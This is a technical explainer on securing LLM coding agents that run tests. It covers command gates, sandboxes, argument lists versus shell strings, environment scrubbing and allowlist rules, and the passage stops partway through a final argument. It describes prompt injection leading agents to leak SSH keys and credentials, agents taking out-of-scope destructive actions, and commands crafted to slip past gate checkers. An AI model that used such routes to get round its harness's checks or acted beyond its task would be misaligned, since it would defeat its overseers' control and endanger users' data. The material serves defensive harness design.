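# Sandboxing test execution for LLM coding agents: command allowlists, argument lists and scrubbed environments

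## How a coding agent runs tests and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a large language model joined to a program, called the harness, that reads files, edits them and runs commands on a real computer at the model's request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. A harness can be small; Mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline in the sample, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line.

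Coding agents routinely run a project's tests, which are short programs that call its code and compare the results with what the developers expect. A test runner, such as pytest for Python, finds the tests, loads and runs them, and reports which ones failed. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers 13 open-source agents and lists the cycle of generating, testing and repairing code as one of five building blocks of their control loops. In one of these agents, Aider, the harness runs the tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds. Of the 13, only Moatless Tools gives the model a separate tool for running tests or style checks. The other agents that let the model run commands use their general command tool for testing, so a test run has the same permissions as any other command.

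Tests usually run with the authority of the person or server that started the agent, yet they may load code that the model just wrote or that a stranger submitted. Harness builders limit the run at different points: they check commands before running them, start programs without a shell, keep secrets out of the new process, and confine the process with operating-system features, containers or virtual machines.

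### One run, from proposal to result

For example, an agent that has edited `parser.py` in a Python repository might propose to run `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q`. The path selects one test file, and `-q` shortens the output.

The model produces only text, including structured requests for commands. The University of Vermont's guidance for Claude users explains that the model requests a tool and the tool carries out the action. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to a tool that the company has since replaced, describes a minimal version of this loop. The developer's program sends the model the conversation and a notice that a command tool is available, then checks the reply for a command request. If it finds one, it runs the command on a machine that the developer or user provides and sends the output back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no command request.

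The guide's short Python example runs the requested command without checking it first, as noted in a code comment. A working harness adds a check before running the command. This check, the command gate, allows the command, refuses it or asks a person. How often it asks is configurable. OpenAI describes three common policies for Codex: `untrusted` means asking before any command outside a trusted set, `on-request` means asking when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, and `never` means not asking.

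If the gate allows pytest, the harness can pass the whole command line to a shell, a program such as bash that rewrites the line by its own rules and starts other programs. Or it can give the operating system an argument list, `["pytest", "tests/test_parser.py", "-q"]`, without using a shell. OpenAI's examples use an argument list.

While pytest runs, the harness reads its output and times the run. A fuller version of OpenAI's example waits at most ten seconds, whatever timeout the model requested, then kills pytest and any processes it started. Many real test suites need longer. If pytest finishes in time, it returns a numeric exit status, which is 0 if every test passed and 1 if some failed. The example code adds a line about any non-zero status to the output, and the harness sends the whole text to the model, which reads the error and may edit `parser.py` again.

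Returning test output to the model also carries risks. If the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever a test prints leaves the machine, so a failing test that prints its configuration can send a password along with the error message. The output can also contain instructions, which then become part of the model's input.

### What the new process inherits

On Linux, a harness typically starts pytest by copying its own process and loading a new program into the copy with the `execve` system call. This call replaces the program running in an existing process. Ubuntu's *execve* manual page warns that people often misleadingly describe it as executing a new process. The call takes a program path, an argument list and an environment, which is a set of `name=value` strings. The process keeps most of its other attributes.

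The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *exec(3p)* lists the attributes that a process keeps when it starts a new program, including the working directory, the real user and group identities, the resource limits and the controlling terminal. Files and network connections that the caller had open also stay open, unless the caller marked them to close on exec. The working directory lets the relative path `tests/test_parser.py` resolve to the right file. The user identity matters more for safety. The kernel checks file permissions against it, so pytest can read and write whatever the developer can, anywhere on the disk.

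Running `pytest` starts with a search for a file of that name in the directories listed in the PATH variable. On Linux, the file is usually a short Python script whose first line names an interpreter, a program that runs code supplied to it as text or files. The kernel starts that interpreter and passes it the script's path, followed by the remaining arguments. By approving `pytest`, the gate therefore approves a Python process that can run any Python code it loads.

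The harness also determines which environment variables a command receives, often by keeping a default. Python's `subprocess` module, which many harnesses use to start programs, passes on the current process's whole environment unless the programmer supplies another. One version of the Python example in OpenAI's guide copies the harness's entire environment to the command, while another passes only PATH and any variables in the model's request.

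For the parser test the choice makes a large difference, because the harness's own environment holds these ten variables:

| Variable | What it holds |
|---|---|
| PATH | Directories to search for programs |
| HOME | The user's home directory |
| LANG | Language and character encoding |
| PYTHONPATH | Extra directories from which Python loads code |
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | The key with which the harness calls its model |
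| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | The secret part of a login to an Amazon cloud account |
| DATABASE_URL | The address of a database, with a password in it |
| PGPASSWORD | A password for PostgreSQL, a database system |
| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | The location of a socket, through which programs can use the developer's SSH login keys |
| TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM | A switch for a text-processing library |

Four of the values contain a secret. SSH_AUTH_SOCK contains only the path to a socket, but a process that can connect to that socket can log in to other machines as the developer without having the key. A parser test needs neither the secrets nor the socket. But if the harness passes a copy of its environment to pytest, pytest gets all ten variables, and by default so does every process that pytest starts.

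### Mistakes, injected text and hostile code

A test run can do damage without any attacker, because a model can misread its task or do more than the user asked. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and cites a measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. That figure is the top of a range from one paper, and it counts out-of-scope actions whether or not they did damage. Such an action can still be harmful. For example, after the parser test passes, the agent might run the project's whole test suite without being asked. If another test starts by emptying its database tables, and DATABASE_URL points to the live database, the run deletes live data.

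Files and data that the agent can easily reach are the most exposed to this kind of error. A credential can end up in a log or the conversation, network access lets a mistake affect systems that other people share, and a test that keeps starting processes can bring the machine to a halt. Refusing one command may not prevent the harm, because the model can respond to a failed command by trying a different one, as OpenAI's guide to the local shell notes.

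In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text in a file, web page or tool result, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the parser repository, the text could be in a sample input under `tests/` or in the report of the bug the agent is trying to fix. Credentials and network access are especially dangerous together, because an attacker who wants the credentials also needs a way to get them out. Anthropic gives the example of a compromised agent that, without network isolation, could send out the user's SSH keys. An attacker can also use writable files to leave something for a later session, and can change the machine's settings if the agent is allowed to.

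OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that an agent affected by prompt injection may fetch and follow more untrusted instructions. By default, Codex therefore runs local commands without network access and answers web searches from a stored index instead of live pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the search results as untrusted.

Hostile code can run even when the model behaves perfectly. For example, `parser.py` may import a package whose latest release contains malicious code, or the agent may be checking a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to the project) that alters `tests/test_parser.py`. In either case, the code runs when pytest loads it. It can then read all ten variables the process inherited and every file the developer can read, and it can connect to any address the machine can reach. On a build server that handles many projects, the attacker may be after the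 machine itself, because other people's code and keys pass through it.

OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox and approvals switched off, a malicious project can take anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. Rashidi also confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, that let a hostile repository run code or extract API keys before the user had agreed to trust it.

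One run can combine these sources, as when injected text leads the model to install a hostile package, but their remedies differ. A better model makes fewer mistakes and follows fewer planted instructions, but it offers no protection against code in a dependency that it never read. Rashidi similarly separates prompt injection, which concerns what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still start something dangerous, but the surrounding system can stop even a manipulated model by refusing the action.

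### Gate and sandbox

A command gate controls which commands may start, while a sandbox limits what a process can do once it is running. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies permission rules before a command runs, based on the command string and, in one mode, a second model's judgment of whether the command is safe. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and its children, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Codex likewise separates its approval policy from its sandbox mode.

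In the parser example, the gate checks only the command string `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q`, which almost any rule set for a Python project would rightly allow. But pytest loads the test file, which imports `parser.py`, and the model has just rewritten `parser.py`. If the new version contains a line that deletes the developer's home directory, the deletion happens inside a process that the gate has already approved. The command is identical whether the new code is harmless or destructive, so checking the command more strictly would not distinguish the two.

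A sandbox that blocks network access and allows writes only inside the repository would prevent that deletion and stop the code from sending the API key to a stranger's server. It does not protect the repository itself. Developers want the agent to edit files there, so the operating system allows those writes, and it cannot distinguish an edit the user wants from one that destroys a day's uncommitted work. If the agent proposes to delete the whole `tests` directory, a gate can refuse or ask the user, but the sandbox would allow it.

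Network rules leave a similar gap. A project may need to fetch code from the same host it publishes to, and a rule that allows access to the host allows both. Claude Code users can require approval before every `git push`, the command that publishes changes, even when it runs inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's permission rules apply to all its ordinary tools, including those that edit files and fetch web pages, while its sandbox, which is off by default, covers shell commands and the processes they start. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run most commands without asking, which appeals to users tired of approving test runs. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to retry it outside, and by default a rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A developer who allowlisted pytest to avoid repeated prompts may therefore have also allowed it to run outside the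 sandbox. A setting turns these retries off.

Harnesses differ in how much they rely on permission gates and on confinement. In the releases that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Codex had both, with confinement on Linux, macOS and Windows. OpenCode had detailed permission rules but no confinement by the operating system. Mini-SWE-agent could run its commands in a container, but its gate was little more than an optional confirmation step. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, ran its built-in tools with neither. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That objection is fair, but Pi leaves each user to supply the confinement.

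The harness sets the argument list and the environment when it starts the process, after the gate has approved the command and before any test code runs. They belong to neither layer and need separate attention, because a sandbox does not automatically empty the environment. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to withhold. Unless the user names the variables to withhold or turns on a separate scrubbing option, the sandboxed pytest still starts with the database password and the cloud key in its memory.

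## Argument lists instead of shell strings

An argument list is a sequence of strings that the operating system passes to a new process. By convention, the first string is the program's name. Each later string reaches the program as one argument, whatever characters it contains, because the operating system does not interpret spaces, quotation marks, dollar signs or line breaks. A command string is text in the shell's language, which a shell parses to determine which programs to start and which arguments to give them.

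For `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q`, both methods give the same result. They differ when a file name contains unusual characters, such as a space or a dollar sign, both of which Linux allows. Suppose the repository also contains `tests/test_parse $USD.py`, which checks how the parser reads dollar prices.

### How a shell turns a line into arguments

The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems that defines the shell, fixes the order of the steps. With the line `pytest tests/test_parse $USD.py -q`, written without quotation marks, a shell does the following:

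1. It breaks the line into words and operators (`|`, `&&`, `>` and so on) and groups them into commands. An unquoted space ends a word, so the file name comes apart at once, into `tests/test_parse` and `$USD.py`.
2. It performs the expansions. A leading `~` becomes a home directory, a variable becomes its value, `$(...)` becomes the output of the command inside it, and `$((...))` becomes the result of a calculation. If no variable has the name USD, `$USD.py` shrinks to `.py`.
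3. It splits the results of unquoted expansions into fields, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks. Here it finds nothing to split. If USD held `1.10 EUR`, the word would become two, `1.10` and `EUR.py`.
4. It treats a word with an unquoted `*`, `?` or `[` as a file-name pattern and replaces it with the names that match. The example has none, but pytest uses square brackets to name the cases of a repeated test, as in `test_number[1]`. If no file matches, sh and bash leave such a word alone, while zsh, the default shell on macOS, stops with an error.
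5. It removes the quotation marks and backslashes that served as quoting in the original line.

The shell then carries out any redirections, such as `> log.txt`, which never appear among the program's arguments. Finally, it finds the program and starts it with the argument list it has built. Before the other expansions, Bash also performs what GNU's *Shell Expansions* calls brace expansion, which turns `test_{a,b}.py` into the two words `test_a.py` and `test_b.py`.

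The result depends on how the writer of the line quoted the name:

| How the harness starts the run | Argument list for pytest |
|---|---|
| Shell, no quotes | `["pytest", "tests/test_parse", ".py", "-q"]` |
| Shell, name in double quotes | `["pytest", "tests/test_parse .py", "-q"]` |
| Shell, name in single quotes | `["pytest", "tests/test_parse $USD.py", "-q"]` |
| Direct execution | `["pytest", "tests/test_parse $USD.py", "-q"]` |

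Double quotes keep a file name together, but the shell still expands any variable in it. Single quotes preserve every character unless the name contains an apostrophe, which closes the quotes early.

Models usually quote shell arguments correctly, and a quoting mistake mostly leads to a confusing "file not found" error and another attempt. The danger is greater when the harness inserts a file name into a prepared shell command. If the name contains a semicolon or `$(...)`, the shell runs part of the name as a command. Passing the name through a shell variable is less dangerous because the shell may split the value or match it against file names, but does not search it for further commands.

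### The same run in Python

Here is the direct version. The program sits in a virtual environment, a directory that holds Python and the project's packages:

```python
import subprocess

result = subprocess.run(
    ["/srv/venvs/parser/bin/pytest", "tests/test_parse $USD.py", "-q"],
    cwd="/srv/parser",
    env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LANG": "C.UTF-8"},
    capture_output=True,
    text=True,
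    timeout=120,
)
```

And this is the shell version:

```python
result = subprocess.run(
    "pytest tests/test_parse $USD.py -q",
    shell=True,
    cwd="/srv/parser",
    capture_output=True,
    text=True,
    timeout=120,
)
```

According to the manual for Python's *subprocess* module, `shell=True` on Linux is equivalent to running the list `["/bin/sh", "-c", "pytest tests/test_parse $USD.py -q"]`. Both methods use an argument list, but with `shell=True` the list goes to the shell, and the file name is only part of one long argument. Without `shell=True`, Python never starts a shell implicitly, so a caller can safely pass any shell metacharacter to a program.

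Passing an argument list together with `shell=True` is a mistake. Given `["pytest", "tests/test_parser.py"]`, the shell runs only `pytest` as the command and treats the path as an argument to the shell itself. Pytest then starts with no path and runs the whole test suite, which in the earlier example included a test that empties the live database.

The two versions also fail differently. If the program does not exist, direct execution raises an exception in the harness, while a shell starts and returns exit status 127. If a command times out, Python kills only the process it started. With `shell=True`, that may be just the shell, so pytest can keep running. Direct execution kills pytest but not any processes pytest launched. OpenAI's longer example starts each command in its own session so that the harness can kill those too.

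### Splitting a string is not the same as receiving a list

Python's `shlex.split` function splits a string into words by rules close to a shell's. A harness that splits the model's command string this way and runs the result directly avoids the shell, but it cannot recover argument boundaries that were never marked in the string. From the unquoted line, `shlex.split` produces `tests/test_parse` and `$USD.py` as separate arguments. The shell would have replaced the variable, which `shlex` leaves unchanged, so the result matches neither the shell's behavior nor the intended command.

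Operators cause a similar mismatch, because `shlex` splits the model's command into words without interpreting the shell syntax. If the harness splits `pytest tests && git diff` this way, it makes a single call to pytest with `&&`, `git` and `diff` among the arguments. `shlex` also removes the backslashes from a Windows path, so `tests\test_parser.py` becomes `teststest_parser.py`.

When the model supplies a list, the boundaries between arguments are already explicit. OpenAI's older command tool sent requests as lists, and the example code called `shlex.split` only if it received a string instead. Python's manual recommends the function for a narrower purpose, helping a programmer see how a known command divides into arguments.

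A harness can also discard correct argument boundaries. An example in the reference for LangChain, a library for building agents, receives the model's list from that same OpenAI tool, joins the strings with spaces and passes the result to `exec`, a Node.js function that runs a shell. Joining the strings turns the correct list for the dollar-price test back into the unquoted line.

### Command injection and argument injection

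MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses. The CWE has separate entries for two errors that argument lists affect very differently.

MITRE's *CWE-78* covers command injection, in which outside input changes which commands run. In one variant, the programmer chooses the program and lets outsiders supply an argument, and a separator such as `;` in the argument starts another program. Passing the arguments separately prevents this, because no shell interprets the separators. In the other variant, the application accepts the entire command from outside. A coding agent's general command tool does this by design, though it would be a flaw in a web form. An argument list gives little protection here, because the program name, which is the first string in the list, also comes from the model and could be `rm`.

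In argument injection, the subject of MITRE's *CWE-88*, the intended program runs but receives an option that the programmer did not expect. MITRE's example is a Perl program that runs `ls -l` on a file name after checking that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The name `-aR` passes the check, and `ls` treats it as two options and lists the entire directory tree. MITRE rates passing arguments separately as highly effective against this weakness, and it does stop a space in the input from creating an additional argument. But in this example, `["/bin/ls", "-l", "-aR"]` has the same effect as the command string, because `ls` treats a leading hyphen as the mark of an option.

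The same thing can happen in a test run. If a repository has a directory named `-x`, passing that name in `["pytest", "-x"]` makes pytest run every test it can find and stop at the first failure. Other test runner options load additional code or write files, so the consequences can be serious. MITRE's entry includes a real case in which a Python dependency manager avoided command injection in its Git commands but still accepted input with a leading hyphen as an option, potentially allowing code execution.

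The usual remedy is to put the separator `--` before file names and other plain values so that the program does not read them as options. For example, `["ls", "-l", "--", "-aR"]` lists a file named `-aR`. Not all programs support the separator. Writing the name as `./-aR` or as an absolute path works even with those that don't, because the argument no longer begins with a hyphen. A harness can also reject names that do not start with a letter or digit.

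### Finding the program

When the first item in an argument list is a name without a slash, such as `pytest`, the system searches the directories in PATH and runs the first match. Anyone who controls PATH, or can write to a directory early in it, therefore controls which program runs. In OpenAI's example, the environment variables in the model's request override those of the harness, including PATH.

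Python's manual recommends giving a program's full path for reliability, partly because the search differs between systems. On Linux, a PATH in the `env` argument determines where to search for the program, and `cwd` changes where a relative path starts. On Windows, neither argument does this without a shell. A harness can look up the program once at startup by calling `shutil.which` with a trusted PATH, then store the result. For Python tools, it can also run a known interpreter with arguments such as `-m pytest`.

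An absolute path determines which file runs, but it doesn't protect the file's contents. Many projects keep their virtual environment inside the repository, where the agent may edit it, which is why the example above uses `/srv/venvs`. Test runners written in JavaScript usually begin with a line that makes the system find `node` through PATH, so the harness needs a sound PATH even when it calls the runner by its absolute path.

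### Programs that start a shell themselves

Even when a harness passes an argument list, the program it runs can start a shell. For example, `["npm", "test"]` makes npm read the `test` script from the project's `package.json` and run it with `sh`, or with `cmd.exe` on Windows. The model can usually edit that script because it is part of the project's code.

Even when the harness passes an argument correctly, make can alter it and the shell that make runs can split it. Suppose a makefile contains the line `pytest $(FILE)` and the harness passes `FILE=tests/test_parse $USD.py` as one argument. Make reads `$USD` as the variable `U`, which is unset, followed by the letters `SD`. It then gives the shell `pytest tests/test_parse SD.py`. The shell splits the name at the space, so pytest looks for two files that do not exist.

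Batch files on Windows are an exception to the advice to use argument lists. Windows starts a process from a single string, so Python joins the list into one, adding quotation marks and backslashes so that most programs can split it correctly. But if the program is a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, Windows may run it in a system shell even if the caller didn't request one. The shell then parses the arguments by its own rules, and Python has not escaped them for it. For batch files with untrusted arguments, Python's manual suggests considering `shell=True`, which makes Python escape the special characters. This affects coding agents because npm on Windows is a batch file, `npm.cmd`. Pytest normally avoids the problem because it is installed as an `.exe`.

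An argument list can also name a shell as the program to run. In `["bash", "-lc", "pytest tests && git diff"]`, the last string is a complete shell program, so a harness that treats this list as direct execution is no safer than one that accepts shell strings.

A shell can't cause this kind of harm if the model writes none of the script it runs. The Java version of OpenAI's example runs each command under a small bash script that cleans up leftover processes. The script is fixed and receives the model's list as separate arguments. It starts the command with `"$@"`, which bash replaces with those arguments, keeping each one separate and unchanged. The name of the dollar-price file would therefore reach pytest intact.

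### What agents lose without a shell

Coding agents often write lines such as `cd backend && pytest -q 2>&1 | tail -n 20`, whose shell operators don't work in a single argument list. The `&&` starts pytest only if the change of directory succeeds, `2>&1` merges error messages into the normal output, and the pipe passes everything to `tail`, which keeps the last 20 lines.

For test runs, the harness can do most of what the shell would. Setting the working directory replaces `cd`, and one setting in `subprocess.run` merges the two output streams. The harness can also shorten the output. Pydantic's *Shell*, a command tool for agents, cuts long results to 50,000 characters by default and keeps the end, where errors and the stack trace usually are. Running pytest directly also reports failures more reliably. Under the POSIX rules, a pipeline returns the exit status of its last command unless the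 `pipefail` option is on. If pytest fails and `tail` succeeds, the pipeline returns 0, and a harness that relies on the exit status records a pass.

Shell strings are harder to replace in exploratory work. With a shell, an agent can search a log, sort the matches and count them in one line. Python's manual shows how to connect two programs without a shell, but a harness programmer has to write that code, and a model can't create the same pipeline through a tool that accepts only argument lists. It needs several calls, with intermediate files between them, or its own script.

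Some harness builders accept the risk of shell strings for their convenience. Mini-SWE-agent passes every command to bash as a string, and Mistral Vibe, Mistral AI's command-line agent, also passes its command strings to a shell. According to its description on PyPI, the Python package index, mini-SWE-agent runs each action as a separate call to `subprocess.run`, so a developer can move execution into a container by substituting `docker exec`. Because no shell session persists, a `cd` in one action doesn't affect the next, which is another reason for the model to chain commands with `&&`.

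Its developers also argue that better models need fewer special tools. *SWE-agent*, a 2024 paper, found that commands designed for language models substantially improved an agent's performance without any change to the model. According to mini-SWE-agent's description on PyPI, more capable models no longer needed much of this a year later. That is a good argument against using special tools to compensate for weak models, but it doesn't apply to tools meant to restrict what an agent can do.

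OpenAI has also moved from lists to strings, and trains its models from GPT-5.2 onward to propose shell commands for the successor to its list-based tool. Bolin's *feat*, a note on a code change in Codex, describes a new variant of the command tool that takes one string instead of a list and typically runs it with `bash -lc`. The `-l` makes bash read the user's startup files first, and these can restore variables that the harness had left out. The model also has to write each string in a particular shell's syntax. Docker's agent tool has to tell the model which shell it will use, because `&&` is a syntax error in Windows PowerShell 5.1.

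An experimental tool from OpenAI is designed to keep the advantages of both shell strings and argument lists. It runs the model's command line in a modified bash inside a sandbox and checks each program just before bash starts it. Because the check comes after all the expansions, it works on a finished argument list and does not have to predict how the shell will interpret the text. The check does not cover redirections, which start no program, so the sandbox has to control which files bash itself can write.

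### A narrow test tool

Running tests is a frequent and predictable task, and a harness can give it a tool of its own with typed parameters: the name of a runner from a fixed set, and a list of test paths. The model fills in these two values and never writes a command. A minimal version in Python looks like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import subprocess

REPO = Path("/srv/parser").resolve()
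RUNNERS = {"pytest": ["/srv/venvs/parser/bin/pytest", "-q"]}
TEST_ENV = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LANG": "C.UTF-8"}

def run_tests(runner: str, paths: list[str]):
    if not paths:
        raise ValueError("name at least one test path")
    command = list(RUNNERS[runner])
    for path in paths:
        full = (REPO / path).resolve(strict=True)
        if not full.is_relative_to(REPO):
            raise ValueError("path is outside the repository")
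        command.append(str(full))
    return subprocess.run(command, cwd=REPO, env=TEST_ENV,
                          capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=120)
```

The runner's name selects an absolute path and fixed options, so neither PATH nor the model can change which executable runs. The function converts each test path to an absolute path and rejects any that does not exist or leads outside the repository, including through symbolic links. Each resulting argument begins with a slash, so pytest cannot parse it as an option. The check for an empty list prevents an accidental run of the whole suite. A fuller version would also accept pytest's notation for a single test, `file.py::test_name`, by splitting off the part after the colons before checking the path.

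Few harnesses besides Moatless Tools offer a typed tool for running tests. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 typed tools in Claude Code, but it still runs tests through its shell tool. The Go library glue (documented on pkg.go.dev) offers something between a typed test tool and a shell. Its tool accepts an argument list from the model, checks the program and working directory against limits the developer sets, and does not let the model add environment variables.

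The narrow tool takes work to maintain because someone must add each runner, and projects' tests have different needs, such as a running database, a build step beforehand, or an option that selects one package. It also controls only how pytest starts, not what the test files do once pytest loads them. But a harness can keep the shell alongside it, running `run_tests` without asking and sending every other command through the gate. The agent can then still use pipes when it needs them, and the user approves fewer routine test runs.

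## Command allowlists and denylists

A narrow test tool fixes the form of a command in advance. For every other command the model proposes, the gate needs rules. A rule is a yes-or-no function of a program and its arguments. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study of the rules that developers write for terminal agents, define it as

`r : C × Aⁿ → {true, false}`

where C is the set of programs on the machine, A is the set of possible argument strings and n is the number of arguments. The rule "the program is pytest and its first argument is `tests/test_parser.py`" returns true for `["pytest", "tests/test_parser.py", "-q"]` and false for `["pytest"]`, which would run the whole suite. A denylist is a set of such rules, and it blocks a command if any of them returns true. An allowlist has the same structure, but a match lets the command run without a question.

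### The order of decision

A typical gate tries the denylist first, then the allowlist, and asks about whatever is left:

```python
def decide(program, args):
    if any(rule(program, args) for rule in denylist):
        return "refuse"
    if any(rule(program, args) for rule in allowlist):
        return "run"
    return "ask"
```

With this order, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. In Claude Code, a rule that denies `aws *` also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if a narrower rule allows it. This is inconvenient for a user who wants one exception, but it lets an administrator enforce a ban in every project.

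Harnesses differ more over explicit ask rules. Anthropic's Claude Code checks them after deny rules and before allow rules, so a user who allows `git *` can add an ask rule for `git push` and still be asked before every push. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent tool that checks allow rules before ask rules, so the same two rules would let the push through. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes an order similar to Claude Code's for that code editor, with a few built-in prohibitions that no setting can override. In OpenCode, according to Barbaste and colleagues, the last matching rule takes precedence, so a later allow rule can cancel an earlier deny rule. Copying rules from one harness to another may therefore change the policy.

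A shell line can hold several commands, and the gate has to judge each of them. The usual principle is that one denied part blocks the line, while an allowed line needs every part allowed. *Sema Code* (2026), a description of an agent of that name, gives the second half as a formula. For a line c made of commands c₁ to cₚ joined by shell operators,

`allow(c) ⟺ head(cᵢ) ∈ W for every i from 1 to p`

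where head is the name of the program and W is the allowlist. The line `pytest tests && git diff` passes only if W contains both pytest and git. Splitting the line correctly is a task in itself, and GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* sets out where a parser for the Copilot SDK should do it: at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, but not inside quotation marks.

### Exact lists, prefixes and wildcards

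Matching only the program's name is the coarsest method and cannot distinguish `git diff` from `git push`. At the other extreme, a rule can require the exact argument list `["pytest", "tests/test_parser.py", "-q"]`. This allows no variation, so the user gets an approval prompt if the model drops the `-q`.

Codex uses prefixes, which fall between the two. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a function, `prefix_rule`, in Starlark, a configuration language with a syntax like Python's that can evaluate rules without side effects such as changing files. A rule for the parser test could look like this:

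```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["pytest", "tests/test_parser.py"],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "The parser tests need no approval",
    match = ["pytest tests/test_parser.py -q"],
    not_match = ["pytest", "pytest -q tests/test_parser.py"],
)
```

Codex compares the pattern with the start of the argument list, position by position, and ignores any arguments after that. A position in the pattern can also hold a list of alternatives, such as `["view", "list"]`. The last two fields hold examples that test the rule. When Codex loads the file, it checks that the rule matches the first set and not the second, so an author finds a mistake before the rule takes effect. The decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision.

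Claude Code matches text, with `*` standing for any characters, including spaces. The corresponding rule in its settings file is:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(pytest tests/test_parser.py *)"]
  }
}
```

The final space and asterisk also cover the command with nothing after it. Without the space, the rule would match any longer word that starts the same way, just as `ls*` matches `lsof`. Without any asterisk, the rule would match one exact command. The two rules look equivalent, but they differ on common variations:

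| Command | Codex rule matches | Claude Code rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q` | Yes | Yes |
| `pytest -q tests/test_parser.py` | No | No |
| `pytest tests/test_parser.py tests/test_db.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `timeout 60 pytest tests/test_parser.py -q` | No | Yes |
| `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q 2>&1 \| tail -n 20` | No | Yes |

The second row is a harmless command that neither rule matches because the option comes first. The third is more serious if `test_db.py` is the test that empties database tables, because both rules accept any ending to the command and so approve it. Only an exact rule, or a typed tool that checks every path, would block it.

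The last two rows differ because the tools treat shell syntax differently. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout`, before it matches a rule, and it needs no rule for a built-in set of read-only commands, including `tail`. Codex splits a shell line only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a redirection, variable, substitution or file-name pattern, Codex treats the whole script as a single argument to bash, which the pytest rule does not match. This approach avoids some wrong guesses about complicated lines but also misses some correct ones.

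A Codex `allow` rule makes the matching command run outside the sandbox. By default, Codex already runs commands in the workspace without asking, as long as they stay inside the sandbox. If the parser test needs no network and writes nothing outside the repository, the user gains nothing from the rule above and loses the sandbox's protection. The rule makes sense only for a test that fails inside the sandbox, and even then `prompt` may be the better decision.

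### Evaluating the syntax of a command

Some harnesses parse the command to use its structure. OpenCode does this for bash and PowerShell with tree-sitter, a library that turns source code into a syntax tree. When a user permanently approves a command, OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to determine how many words identify the operation. The number is two for git, so approving a commit creates the rule `git commit *`, which does not cover `git push`. OpenCode also identifies the paths that file commands refer to and prompts the user separately about any outside the project.

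Mistral Vibe also parses commands with tree-sitter. According to *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), the agent combines lists of permitted and forbidden prefixes with a path check and special checks for 15 individual programs. The program-specific checks are needed because a parser can separate a program from its options, but someone still has to record what each option does.

Ben Simon (2026), in *GuardFall*, tested eleven open-source agents for the security company Adversa AI, found that ten could run destructive commands past their safeguards in at least one common configuration, and recommended the evaluator in Continue, a coding assistant, as the model for a fix. The evaluator gives each command one of three verdicts, which amount to run, ask and block, after five steps:

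1. It splits the command into the words that bash would produce, so that quotation marks don't affect later comparisons. Ben Simon found a library called shell-quote doing this work, while Li lists a hand-written parser in the November 2026 version.
2. It looks for variables. Their values are unknown until the shell runs, so a command that contains one needs the user's permission, whatever the program.
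3. It finds command substitutions and evaluates the inner command by the same procedure. The verdict on the whole can't be more permissive than the verdict on that part.
4. It checks where pipes lead. A test run piped into `tail` raises no concern at this step, but one piped into `python` or `bash` needs permission, because the evaluator cannot tell what the interpreter will receive.
5. It compares the command with a list of destructive operations, such as formatting a disk. A match blocks the command regardless of the user's settings.

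When steps 2 to 4 find a difficult shell construct, they sensibly leave the decision to a person instead of trying to predict what the shell will do. In Ben Simon's tests, none of 21 commands written to slip past the evaluator ran without a prompt, and the evaluator also blocked or required approval for all 12 plainly destructive commands. It is still weak on individual command options, since step 5 covers only the best-known cases.

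These checks also trigger prompts during ordinary work. A mention of `$HOME` triggers step 2, and creating a directory named after today's date triggers step 3. Such prompts tempt users to turn them off, and Continue's command-line tool has an automatic mode that runs commands with an "ask" verdict without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-76072 Detail*, an August 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that this left an incomplete denylist as the only barrier in unattended runs. Keeping the "ask" verdict binding, as Ben Simon proposes, would reduce this problem.

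Even a good parser leaves a structural problem if the harness then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li compared the command checkers of eight agents with what bash did and found that each checker approved some commands that broke a read-only policy. Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, is a gate that parses each command only once. It accepts a restricted subset of bash and turns the line into a plan of programs and arguments. It checks the arguments against a specification of what each program may do, then starts the programs directly with the approved arguments, without a shell.

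ShellPlan blocked all 4,174 attack cases and typically added little more than a millisecond per task. Six leading models completed all 36 standard development tasks under it. In a wider test with ten models and some harder tasks, they completed 74 of 100, compared with 93 without a gate. Most of the difference came from smaller models that had trouble rewriting their commands in the permitted subset. The restriction seems to hinder capable agents little, but someone has to write a specification for every program it covers.

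### From the form of a command to its effect

Better matching cannot remove a more basic limit, which follows from three premises. The first is that a gate decides before the command runs, based on the command's form (the program's name, its arguments and perhaps the surrounding shell syntax). Chen and Lin include this in their definition, where a rule depends on what an invocation looks like, and what the invocation does is determined only when it runs.

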